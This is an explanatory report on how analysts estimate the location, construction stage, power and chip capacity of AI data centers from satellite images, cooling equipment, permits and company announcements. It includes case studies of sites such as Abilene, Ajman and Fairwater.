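# Tracking AI data centers with satellite imagery, power records and open sources

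## Why AI computing leaves traces outside the building

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses large computer systems. In an AI data center, the computers use chips specialized for artificial intelligence. Owners publish little about what is inside, but outsiders can still estimate how much computing a site holds because computing on this scale uses as much electricity as a city. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that brings in the power and removes the heat is mostly outdoors.

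A chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy, so a processor that draws one kilowatt of power gives off one kilowatt of heat. Removing that heat takes more electricity. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* attributes roughly half or more of a data center's power demand to the computing equipment and much of the rest to cooling.

### Chips, power and the units for both

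An AI chip is a processor built to carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, but Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and Huawei (Ascend) also make their own. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run (the long calculation that produces a model) is measured in total FLOP.

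Since the chips differ so much in speed, a bare count of them means little. Researchers convert the count into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the largest public database of these sites, gives the conversion as:

H100e = (number of chips × peak 8-bit FLOP per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

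Ten thousand chips, each twice as fast as an H100, count as 20,000 H100e. The unit measures the most computing the chips could do, not how much they do. It also suits training better, since 8-bit arithmetic is common there. Companies that run finished models often use numbers with fewer bits, so two chips could rank differently for that work than they do in H100e.

AI chips sit in servers with ordinary processors, memory and networking parts, and the servers sit in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs, and its processors use over 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A rack in a data center without AI commonly uses about 10 kilowatts. Fans and air conditioners can cool an ordinary server room, but a hall full of 100-kilowatt racks needs liquid cooling and heavy machinery that has to stand outside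 to remove the heat.

Each layer of equipment adds to the power bill. IT power is the electrical power that all the servers and network equipment can draw. Facility power is what the whole site can draw, with cooling, lighting and electrical losses included. Epoch AI has worked out the ratios between the layers from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems and from industry surveys. For a site with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power they give:

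| Layer | Ratio to the layer above | Power |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips alone | | 57 MW |
| Servers | 1.53 | 88 MW |
| All IT equipment | 1.14 | 100 MW |
| Whole facility | 1.4 | 140 MW |

The chips get about 41 percent of the total. The last ratio in the table is the peak PUE, facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. The industry's ordinary PUE (power usage effectiveness) compares energy consumed over a period, usually a year. It tends to be slightly lower because the cooling plant is built for the hottest afternoon and does less work for most of the year. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. If a hyperscaler owned the same 100 MW of IT equipment, it would need 120 MW of facility power capacity.

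All these figures are capacities. Average consumption is lower, typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity by Epoch AI's estimate, because machines sit idle or go down for maintenance. The 140 MW site would average between 84 and 112 MW.

### A 100 MW site from the grid to the fans

Before the site can take power from the public grid, its developer files an interconnection request, an application to the utility or grid operator to connect a new load. A load this large needs a high-voltage transmission line, typically at 138,000 volts or more. The high voltage saves energy because losses in a wire grow with the square of the current. Sending the same power at 33,000 volts instead of 230,000 takes seven times the current and wastes almost fifty times as much energy.

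Such voltages are dangerous near a building, so the line ends at a substation on or beside the site, where transformers step the voltage down. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes a 150 MW campus that would use two large transformers, or three if the owner wants a spare. The 140 MW example needs about the same number. In satellite images of American sites, a substation usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it, but in China or the Gulf it may be under a roof.

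Some owners install gas turbines on site instead of waiting for a grid connection, which is called generating behind the meter. The plan for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was to start this way and connect to the grid as it grew. On-site generation replaces the traces of a grid connection with different ones, because turbines have exhaust stacks and need air-quality permits.

Smaller transformers along the walls of the data halls lower the voltage from the substation to 415 volts. Each has a backup generator beside it, usually a diesel unit of 2 to 3 MW. Supplying the full 140 MW during a grid failure would take 47 of the 3 MW generators or 70 of the 2 MW ones, lined up in long rows. Some owners buy less backup than that, and at the largest AI sites the generators increasingly fall short of the full load. Indoor batteries supply power for the minute or so that the diesels need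 to start.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Nvidia's GB200 racks draw up to 130 kilowatts each. At that upper figure, 88 MW of servers comes to about 675 racks and 48,600 chips.

The energy then has to leave the building as heat. Liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips, picks up their heat and passes it to a loop of water, which carries it out of the hall. There are two common ways to move the heat from this water into the atmosphere. In the first, a chiller (in effect a very large refrigerator) moves the heat into a second loop of water that runs to a cooling tower, where part of the water evaporates. In the second, an air-cooled chiller blows outside air across its refrigerant coils, which saves water but uses more electricity.

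The cooling plant at the example site must remove the 100 MW from the IT equipment plus some heat from power supplies and lights. A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI estimates their combined capacity at about 210 MW, or 30 MW per tower, so four such towers would be enough for the example site. If evaporation removed all the heat, the four towers would lose a little over 40 liters of water per second. Air-cooled chillers would not need this water supply, but the site would need rows of them, each a long box with dozens of small fans on top. Both types of equipment are visible in satellite images. Because the size and number of the fans limit how much heat can leave, an analyst can use them to estimate IT power.

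The heat must leave the building, but the owner doesn't have to use cooling equipment that is easy to recognize. Amazon's standard buildings show no obvious fans from above and can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less and less workable as racks get denser. That seems right for the newest hardware, but it doesn't make existing buildings easier to identify.

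### Who tracks these sites, and why

The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI opened its database of AI data centers in November 2025 with 13 American sites. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) lists the public, researchers, policymakers and investors as the intended readers. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at the institute, said the motive was that insiders have a lot of proprietary data about AI that many other people lack. The database has since grown to 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. The institute estimates that these sites hold somewhat under half of the world's AI compute.

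The research firm SemiAnalysis does similar work on many more buildings for paying customers. For its *Datacenter Industry Model*, it tracks more than 5,000 facilities using property records, permits, public-records requests and satellite images. Subscribers get a workbook with quarterly updates. Cloud companies buy it to watch their rivals, chip and equipment makers want to know where their products will be used and which sites are running late, and investors want evidence about construction that is independent of press releases.

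Local campaigners use maps to track proposed data centers. *America's Data Centers, Mapped and Sourced*, a tracker from the public-lands group More Than Just Parks, lets residents search by ZIP code for projects proposed nearby. It lists 2,182 American facilities and projects, of which 909 are running, and also counts 572 projects that were stopped or paused. These lists cover data centers of every kind, so their totals are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

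Utilities and their regulators worry about power supply and who pays for it. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states, proposed a registry of large power users in July 2026. Under the plan, users could have their power curtailed in a shortage, Aton (2026) reported in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*. By December, federal regulators had approved a rule requiring utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a large-load registry, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The Energy Department wants continuous tracking of whether each project enters service or is delayed, scaled back or cancelled. Howland (2026) reported in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the department wants this because it thinks the cost of new power plants should fall on the customers who caused it.

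The United States has no comprehensive measurement of what its data centers consume, so even its government needs outside estimates. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) project that data centers could use 11.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2030, based on modeled equipment shipments rather than meter readings. The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026) began voluntary pilot surveys in March, and in November it proposed an annual survey of every data center with at least 1 MW of IT capacity, about 1,400 in all. Senator Warren's office explained in *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) that senators who pressed for the data want to hold companies to their promises to pay a fair share of utility costs.

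The EIA's proposed survey of data center energy use will not replace the tracking of individual sites. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) notes that the agency would publish only aggregates, and that each round would cover the previous year. That delay matters because the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

Security is the remaining motive. In October 2026, the University of Virginia's National Security Institute launched a tracker that shows data centers alongside energy, water and land-use data. Cole (2026), in *New U.S. Data Center Ecosystem Tracker Brings AI Infrastructure Into View*, ties the tracker to American competition with China. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, discusses future international agreements on AI that satellite images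 could help verify.

### Three questions to keep apart

These groups all look at much the same evidence, but they do not all use it to answer the same question, and a good answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another.

Physical evidence is most useful for estimating how much compute exists, but inferring the chips inside a building from its cooling fans is less certain. FAS cites an objection that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz raised in late 2024 that satellite images do not readily show the number of chips, their type or the power they consume. Chip type makes a large difference to how much compute a site can hold for a given amount of power. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Abilene campus has about 1,240 H100e per megawatt of IT power, while Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 790. A site with 100 MW of IT power could therefore hold 124,000 H100e or 79,000, depending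 on which chips its owner bought. FAS responds that images still support broad capacity estimates, which are easier to defend than chip counts, and provide an independent check on construction.

A bottom-up estimate of the world's AI computing adds up individual sites, while a top-down estimate starts from chip production and sales without locating the chips. A gap between the two may come from undeclared sites, whose owners hide their existence or purpose from outside observers. More often it will come from a detection floor, the size below which a method no longer reliably finds a data center. The example site is close to the size at which coverage becomes patchy, and Epoch AI warns that many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

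An observer can't tell from a site's chillers who uses the compute or for what, because that depends on contracts and schedules. The arrangement at the Abilene campus is public. Crusoe develops the campus, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner, and OpenAI is the user. At other sites, the rental arrangement is often secret. The user can run three kinds of work on the chips. Training makes a model, experiments test research ideas, many of which don't work out, and inference runs the finished model for the people who use it.

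In *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), Ostrovsky puts a recent frontier training run at around 10^26 FLOP. A site with 100,000 H100e could complete that in six days at peak speed, or in two and a half weeks at a more realistic third of peak. So a site that could train a leading model might spend most of the year on other work. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs. The buildings look the same from above whatever work is going on inside, which is one reason the advocacy group ARI, in *Information is Power* (2026), wants Congress to require electricity reports that separate training from inference.

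An AI system's capability depends on algorithms and data as well as chips. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If better methods halve that amount, a 100 MW site can do what used to take 200 MW, without any new construction or cooling equipment. Such gains on a fixed stock of chips are called software-only progress. Ostrovsky notes that software and hardware improvements are rapidly cutting the cost of any given level of capability, but companies have so far spent the savings on bigger models, so construction has continued.

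The sections below follow the order in which an observer would work, from finding a site and dating its construction to estimating its size from its cooling equipment, determining whether it is running, and checking the result against power records and chip sales. Later sections cover the search for undeclared sites and attempts to learn who uses the compute and for what. The last part covers how much of AI progress this evidence can still show when the gains come from better algorithms.

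## Finding a data center and dating its construction

Most searches for a data center begin with a written source. Epoch AI takes its leads from company announcements, news stories, social media posts, commercial databases and its own older list of computing clusters. The Abilene campus was already on that list, and the data firm Aterio reported the Goodnight site. Sometimes a search for one site turns up another. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch's analysts found Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

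When a lead names only a city or county, the analyst searches the area by eye for large patches of newly cleared land, starting with free satellite images that are coarse but recent. The analyst then checks only the promising patches in sharper images. If that fails, the analyst goes back to documents, because a permit often gives a more exact address.

Analysts can also locate a planned data center from a developer's drawing. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), the transcript of a public training session, uses a rendering of a planned data center in North Carolina as an example. The rendering shows a stretch of US Highway 64, a property line, what looks like a creek, and a scale bar. Mapping software can stretch the drawing until these features line up with the real road and boundary. The analyst can then see the project's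 outline on a map before construction starts.

### What the images show and what they cost

Almost all of this work uses electro-optical images, which record visible and near-infrared sunlight and look like photographs taken from above. Their resolution is the length of ground that one pixel covers.

The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same place every five days at a resolution of 10 meters, and anyone can download the images for free. Each pixel covers 100 square meters, so a data center with a footprint of 100,000 square meters fills about a thousand pixels, enough to see a field turn into bare soil, a road appear or a roof go on. A backup generator the size of a shipping container covers about a third of a pixel, which is too small to make out. At a resolution of 50 centimeters, the same generator is about 24 pixels long and 5 wide.

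FAS recommends images of at least 50-centimeter resolution for picking out the equipment around a data center. The small fans on an air-cooled chiller usually need 30 centimeters or better, and analysts pay for that detail because they use fan counts to estimate a site's power. Google Earth's archive is free and much sharper than Sentinel-2 imagery, but users can't choose the dates of the images.

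Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. FAS puts the price of a single recent, high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. That is affordable for one campus but expensive for a search. Even at $15 per square kilometer, images covering a county of 1,900 square kilometers would cost $28,500. Epoch AI buys existing images and commissions new ones from operators such as Airbus and Vantor, mostly through the reseller SkyWatch.

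Cloud and smoke hide the ground from these cameras. Sentinel-2 passes over a site about 73 times a year, but if cloud covers the site on four passes out of five, a clear view comes only every 25 days on average. The Center for Progressive Reform's free scripts download before-and-after images of any chosen site, and an optional function blends several passes to reduce cloud. The blended image is clearer but has no single date, so it is harder to use for dating construction. An analyst can only place an event between the last image without it and the first image that shows it.

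### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, the main building of a data center is very large, with a flat or gently sloping roof that is often white or pale to reflect the sun. Many warehouses fit the same description. Epoch AI looks for three features that, in combination, separate an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory:

- **Cooling equipment** stands around the building or on its roof, and analysts recognize it by the fans on top.
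- **Backup generators** line the sides of the building as plain, evenly spaced boxes. They have no fans on top, which distinguishes them from chillers, and sometimes have upright exhaust stacks.
- **A substation** stands nearby, even at sites that start out on their own gas turbines, because almost all of them connect to the grid at some point. The transformers distinguish it from a switchyard, which reroutes power without changing the voltage.

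The features that suggest a data center are also common at other sites, such as chillers at factories and backup generators at hospitals. FAS warns that a substation beside a data hall may supply neighboring sites instead. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

The roofed substations of China and the Gulf are harder to recognize than the open gray yards of American campuses, and an analyst who looks only for open yards will miss them. In China, the analyst has to look for cables coming out of a plain rectangular building. In the Gulf, the roof may be there to control the transformers' temperature. Some indoor substations also use gas-insulated switchgear, a compact design that seals the high-voltage parts in gas.

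### Amazon's buildings in Mississippi

Epoch AI learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. Its analysts searched a large part of the county in Google Earth and found a big area of freshly cleared land with buildings that could be data centers. The buildings matched those at an Amazon data center the analysts had already identified in Indiana.

The comparison mattered because Amazon's standard buildings lack visible cooling fans, the most distinctive of the three features. The analysts recognized the design because Amazon had used it before and because they knew from the newspaper report to look for Amazon buildings. Without the report, they would also have had little reason to search that county.

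Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* dates the start of land clearing to October 2, 2023. On March 11, 2025, crews were still installing generators and chillers on the first five buildings. Epoch AI counts those five as operational from June 23, 2025, because their roofs had been complete for about five months by then. That date relies on a rule of thumb about how long the work inside takes after the roof is on, unlike the clearing date, which comes from seeing bare ground. A later entry lists roofs on Buildings 6 and 7, a nearly finished roof on Building 8 and half a roof on Building 9, with no more buildings in operation.

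### Placing a project on the construction sequence

FAS divides the construction of a data center into eight stages:

1. Site clearing
2. Data hall planning
3. Foundation work
4. Steel framing
5. Roofing
6. Cladding, when the walls go on
7. Installation of cooling equipment, ventilation and substations
8. Commissioning, when engineers test and start up the equipment

Clearing and roofing change large areas, so Sentinel-2 images are often enough to date them. For a few months during the foundation stage, the floor of the hall is visible from above before the roof hides it, and FAS suggests that an analyst may be able to see from it how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. Commissioning is the hardest stage to see because most of it happens indoors, and analysts often use thermal images to detect it.

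Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (April 2026) used recent images to check all seven US sites of Stargate, the $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank.

| Site | Image date (2026) | Most advanced work |
|---|---|---|
| Lordstown, Ohio | February 27 | Some land cleared |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | February 6 | Foundations |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | February 14 | Foundations |
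| Saline Township, Michigan | March 12 | Foundations of the first building |
| Milam County, Texas | March 23 | Steel frame and roofing of the first building |
| Shackelford County, Texas | April 14 | Roofing of the first building |
| Abilene, Texas | March 24 | Four of eight buildings operating |

Buildings on a large campus are usually at different stages of construction, so analysts date each one separately. At Port Washington, for example, a later entry in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* describes Buildings 1 and 2 as about half roofed and Building 3's foundation as half finished.

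Build times vary a lot, so knowing a site's construction stage is of limited help in forecasting when it will be finished. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the large sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. FAS uses 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning as the norm for data centers in general. "Finished" can also mean different things. The developer at Shackelford County promised its first building for late 2026, but Epoch AI points out that this is when the tenant receives the building, which still has to be brought into full operation.

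### The Ajman case

The most detailed public comparison of a company's announcements with satellite images covers a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Its builder is Khazna, the largest data center construction firm in the Middle East and North Africa. FAS followed the site through eight free-to-view images, six from Google and two from Sentinel-2.

The first image, taken on May 3, 2024, before Khazna had announced anything, shows two fenced construction yards with some temporary white storage units. On October 15, Khazna said that it had broken ground on a 100,000-square-meter facility with 20 data halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total. Work had indeed begun by then, as a Sentinel-2 image from October 14 shows the outline of the site and a dark line across the disturbed ground. A sharper image from November 16 shows that the line was the start of a paved road.

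The schedule was less believable. Khazna said the facility would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months. These dates don't fit together well, since 15 months from October 2024 is January 2026. Both timelines were also shorter than the usual 18 to 30 months.

On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and bare ground across the eastern part of the building, and FAS concludes that the steel could not have been finished by then. Later images make it very unlikely that Khazna finished it in the 18 days before the announcement. On May 28 and June 10, the building was still at the foundation stage, with what were probably pale concrete slabs going down over a dark base layer. Thin metal supports were close to complete only around August 22, four months after the announcement,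 and the eastern end was still exposed foundation.

FAS allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". For example, steel that a supplier had made and stored elsewhere would not appear in an image of the site. But FAS thinks the announcement was either optimistic or timed to make the work seem further along than it was. The images are good evidence that the frame wasn't standing in April, but much weaker evidence about the company's motives.

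In the same April announcement, Khazna said it expected to complete an "initial project phase" in December 2026, more than a year after the original date for operation. It did not define the phase, but December 2026 is 26 months after the groundbreaking, within the normal range. The last image, from November 13, 2025, fits the new schedule much better than the old one, because the roof was still under construction after the third quarter had ended.

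### The pause at Fairwater

When a project stalls, its site looks the same in satellite images from one month to the next. Epoch AI saw this at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where construction of the second phase paused in January 2025. Epoch AI took the pause as a sign that this phase would take longer than Microsoft had planned.

The pause in early 2025 could, on its own, have meant that Microsoft was short of money, power or customers, or that it had changed its design. Later images support the last explanation. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, by May 15, 2026, new grading for a nine-building design had replaced the original grading, and the main shell of Building 2, next to this area, was almost complete. Epoch AI now projects that the campus will grow from 369 MW of IT power to about 2,260 MW, so the pause was not a retreat from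 AI.

### Measuring delays across many sites

In April 2026, the *Financial Times* used satellite data from SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring to energy traders and investors, to argue that many American projects would run late. About 40 percent of the AI data center sites due in 2026 were at risk of running more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. SynMax says in *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* that it checks more than 2,600 data center projects every week.

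SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* describes the method. The company records when land clearing starts and when the first structure goes up, and compares those dates with the build times of earlier projects. From this it calculates a median date for the start of operation. It also planned to give each project a weekly score of 0 for no progress, 1 for limited progress or 2 for significant progress, so that clients could see a slowdown as it happened. It published four worked examples:

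| Project | Land clearing | First structure | Proposed start | SynMax median | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC01 | Sep 3, 2025 | Mar 3, 2026 | Jun 30, 2026 | Apr 20, 2027 | 10 months late |
| CLT04 | Mar 13, 2026 | None by Apr 23 | Jun 30, 2026 | Dec 12, 2027 | 17 months late |
| CMH-02-1 | Jul 12, 2025 | Nov 13, 2025 | Jun 30, 2026 | Dec 31, 2026 | 6 months late |
| CMH-02-2 | Feb 21, 2026 | Mar 24, 2026 | Dec 31, 2027 | May 11, 2027 | 8 months early |

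The model seems to make its forecasts by adding a typical build time to the latest milestone. For all three projects with a structure, the median forecast date falls exactly 413 days after the first structure appeared. For CLT04, which had none, it falls 639 days after land clearing. The size of the building made no difference in these four cases.

Forecasts based on a typical build time can be accurate for one project and far off for another. At Amazon's Mississippi site, 630 days passed between land clearing and the date on which Epoch AI counts the first buildings as operational, so a 639-day rule would have been off by nine days. At Fairwater, clearing for the first building began on July 14, 2023, and SynMax reports that Microsoft announced full operation on June 23, 2026, 1,075 days later. The same rule would have been off by more than 14 months. A forecast that DC01 will be ten months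 late could therefore be quite far off. The forecast for CLT04 is safer because the site was bare ground with 68 days to go, which is too little time to build a data center. Errors on single projects should partly cancel out in a count of many projects, as long as the typical build time is about right.

Tom's Hardware and SynMax differ on what the 40 percent figure covers and what evidence supports it. Tom's Hardware describes it as a share of data center sites, but SynMax writes of "energy projects", and the company also monitors power plants and gas export terminals. Tom's Hardware reports that the images were cross-checked against public statements, permits and interviews, while SynMax says its own analysis uses no interviews or permits. Both could be true if the newspaper did the cross-checking, but neither Tom's Hardware nor SynMax says so.

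OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy all denied that their projects were late. The dispute over Shackelford County seems to be mostly about which promised date to use. Tom's Hardware gives the second half of 2026 as the delivery date for the whole ten-building campus. In early April, SynMax's images showed six cleared plots with work visible on only one, which would make that date unachievable. Epoch AI's image from April 14 also shows one building well under way, but Epoch AI lists late 2026 as the date for the first building only and expects the whole campus to be complete at the end of 2028. The two groups saw nearly the same progress, but SynMax could call it a long delay and Epoch AI had no reason to. SynMax accepts that measured delays shift because companies quietly change their dates, and it now records both the original date and the current one.

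The choice of projects to sample matters as much as the method. Another widely quoted figure, from Bloomberg and the research firm Sightline, was that half of the American data centers planned for 2026 faced cancellation or delay. SemiAnalysis objected that the sample leaned toward large, publicly announced projects from inexperienced developers, and that most of the projects flagged hadn't started construction. Those projects were never likely to open in 2026. A similar caution applies to an estimate by the energy intelligence firm Currence that 30 to 50 percent of the year's large-scale capacity would be late. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that about 11 of the 16 GW due in 2026 had no visible construction by July. Since data centers take 12 to 18 months to build, the late share would be closer to 70 percent. Satellite images are most useful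 for distinguishing projects that exist only on paper from those being built.

### Why images date sites better than they find them

Heim and Pilz's objection, that images reveal little about chips or power, matters less for dating construction. In the Ajman case, FAS could test all of Khazna's construction claims without knowing anything about the chips.

FAS needed documents as well as images to estimate the power supply at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis. It noticed a third substation about the same size as one that the local utility had labeled as 150 MW, and inferred that the third could also supply about 150 MW. The utility's announcement of an additional 150 MW matched this estimate. From the images alone, FAS could have determined only that the two substations were about the same size.

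A more serious limit is that analysts have to know where to look. FAS doubts that they can reliably find even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings are too generic and their equipment varies too much. Smaller ones may occupy ordinary city buildings and have none of the usual features. Searching widely is also expensive, since one set of sharp images of the 48 contiguous American states (about 8 million square kilometers) would cost $120 million at $15 per square kilometer. The free images cover the whole area, but at 10 meters per pixel a new data center looks much like any other big construction site.

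A data center is also harder to find once it is finished. A site under construction changes from month to month, but a completed one may show nothing new except cars in the parking lot. An analyst who already has the coordinates can still date each stage of construction long after the work has ended, using years of archived images, which are easier to get than recent ones.

Coverage has still improved quickly. 404 Media reported in November 2025 that Epoch AI estimated its database covered 15 percent of the world's AI compute. By December 3, 2026, the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because it is hard to know what a search has missed. Epoch AI is expanding its use of satellite images to look for smaller sites, and automated searches may eventually help.

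The first Ajman image illustrates why it is still hard to recognize an early data center site from satellite imagery. An analyst who saw it in May 2024, five months before Khazna's announcement, would have seen two fenced yards and some storage units near a housing development, with nothing to suggest a data center.

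## Working out power and chip numbers from cooling equipment

After finding a site and dating its buildings, an analyst estimates how much computing they can hold. The chips are indoors and owners often don't disclose a building's power capacity, so Epoch AI usually starts from the cooling equipment. Denain told 404 Media that the team wants to estimate power first because it can relate power to both the amount of compute and the cost of building it.

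Analysts can estimate a data center's power use from its cooling fans, using heat physics and manufacturers' catalogs. To convert that power into a number of chips, they need to know which chips the owner bought. A wrong guess about the chips can cause a larger error than miscounting a row of fans.

### From fans to megawatts

The analyst first identifies the type of cooling, such as the cooling towers at Google's Omaha site or the air-cooled chillers at Abilene, which have 24 fans each. The analyst then counts the units and the fans on each one, and measures the fans' diameter and each unit's footprint.

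To turn these measurements into cooling capacity, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Since the specifications list capacity alongside physical features, a regression (a statistical fit of one quantity to others) can estimate the capacity of a unit that the analyst has only seen from above. For air-cooled chillers, the regression uses the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate model. Two formulas then give the site's power:

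IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units) ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

If a building has 55 chillers, each with a cooling capacity of 2 MW as estimated by the regression, they can remove 110 MW of heat. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.1 gives 100 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 140 MW of facility power.

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the chillers must also remove. It should be between 1 and the peak PUE, because the total heat is more than the IT power but less than the facility power. At a site with a peak PUE of 1.2, choosing the wrong value in that range changes the IT power estimate by at most about 20 percent.

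Epoch AI based its default values for peak PUE partly on industry averages. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data center operators, reports an average PUE of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more, while Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. Air cooling tends to need a higher PUE value than evaporative cooling.

Capacity per unit is the least certain number in the formulas. A fan removes more heat when the water or refrigerant is much hotter than the outside air, so the same machine's capacity can vary considerably with the temperatures at which its owner runs it. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

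### Checking the model at Omaha and Abilene

For the seven cooling towers at the Google building in Omaha, the model gave a combined capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. The cooling industry counts 3 gallons per minute as one cooling tower ton, which stands for 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit figure becomes:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

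The two results differ by less than 1 percent. This is good evidence that the model can predict a tower's nominal rating from its fans, but weaker evidence about the computers in the data center. The industry's conversion implies that the water cools by 10 degrees Fahrenheit (5.6 °C) in the tower. If the water cools by less, the same flow carries away less heat.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power for each building. Using the nominal cooling capacity of 210.5 MW in the formula would give 175 MW, more than twice as much, even with the largest overhead that a peak PUE of 1.2 allows. Running the towers well below their nominal rating and keeping one as a spare could together explain the gap. At Omaha's ratio of towers to IT power, the 100 MW example site would need nine such towers, not the four calculated from their nominal rating.

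Abilene is a better test of the final power figure, because Epoch AI has six sources for it. Some are direct reports of the site's power capacity, and others are results from the cooling and chip models. Their estimates of facility power range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. The highest estimate is 29 percent above that and the lowest is 5 percent below.

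Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the campus 824 MW of IT power as of November 2026, or 103 MW for each of its eight buildings. When four buildings were running, Epoch AI listed 412 MW. It makes sense to use one figure for every building because they are nearly identical, but any error in that figure then affects all eight buildings instead of averaging out.

The model's estimates were nearly perfect in the two checks where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity. In the other checks, Epoch AI had to use another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a chip count, and the estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that value.

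Those percentages probably make the model look more accurate than it will be at a new site. Epoch AI reduced the largest error by tuning the model, partly on the same reference data used to measure the error. Some of the reference values are also estimates.

Epoch AI's published error range for IT power estimates in general is a safer guide. Epoch expects these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. If a site's estimate is 100 MW, the true value should be between 71 and 140 MW, with about a one in five chance that it falls outside that range.

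### When the fans mislead

The worst published error came from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The analysts later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers, which blow air over coils without evaporating water and so remove much less heat per fan. The current estimate for the campus is 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the first figure.

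The analysts could tell that the Fairwater estimate was wrong because it was implausibly high. If the same mistake turned a 75 MW building into a 300 MW one, the estimate would be plausible for a large AI building, and probably only a permit or a company statement would reveal the error.

New hardware may make the type of cooling harder to judge. Nvidia designed its latest system, Vera Rubin, to accept cooling water at 45 °C. Water that warm can often release its heat through dry coolers, which use outside air instead of refrigeration. An analyst who mistook dry coolers for chillers would apply the wrong regression, much as at Fairwater.

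Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans to count, and Epoch AI treats them as outside the scope of its cooling model. This is a large gap, because Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in the world in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW of IT power. For these buildings, analysts have to rely on other evidence, such as permits for backup generators.

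Even a correct power estimate may include computers not used for AI. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, exceed 1 GW, with only about 500 MW dedicated to AI. Cooling equipment cools both ordinary cloud servers and AI chips, so the analyst has to judge separately which buildings to count.

### From megawatts to chips

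Sometimes the owner or developer discloses how many chips a building holds. The analyst can then calculate IT power without looking at the cooling equipment:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

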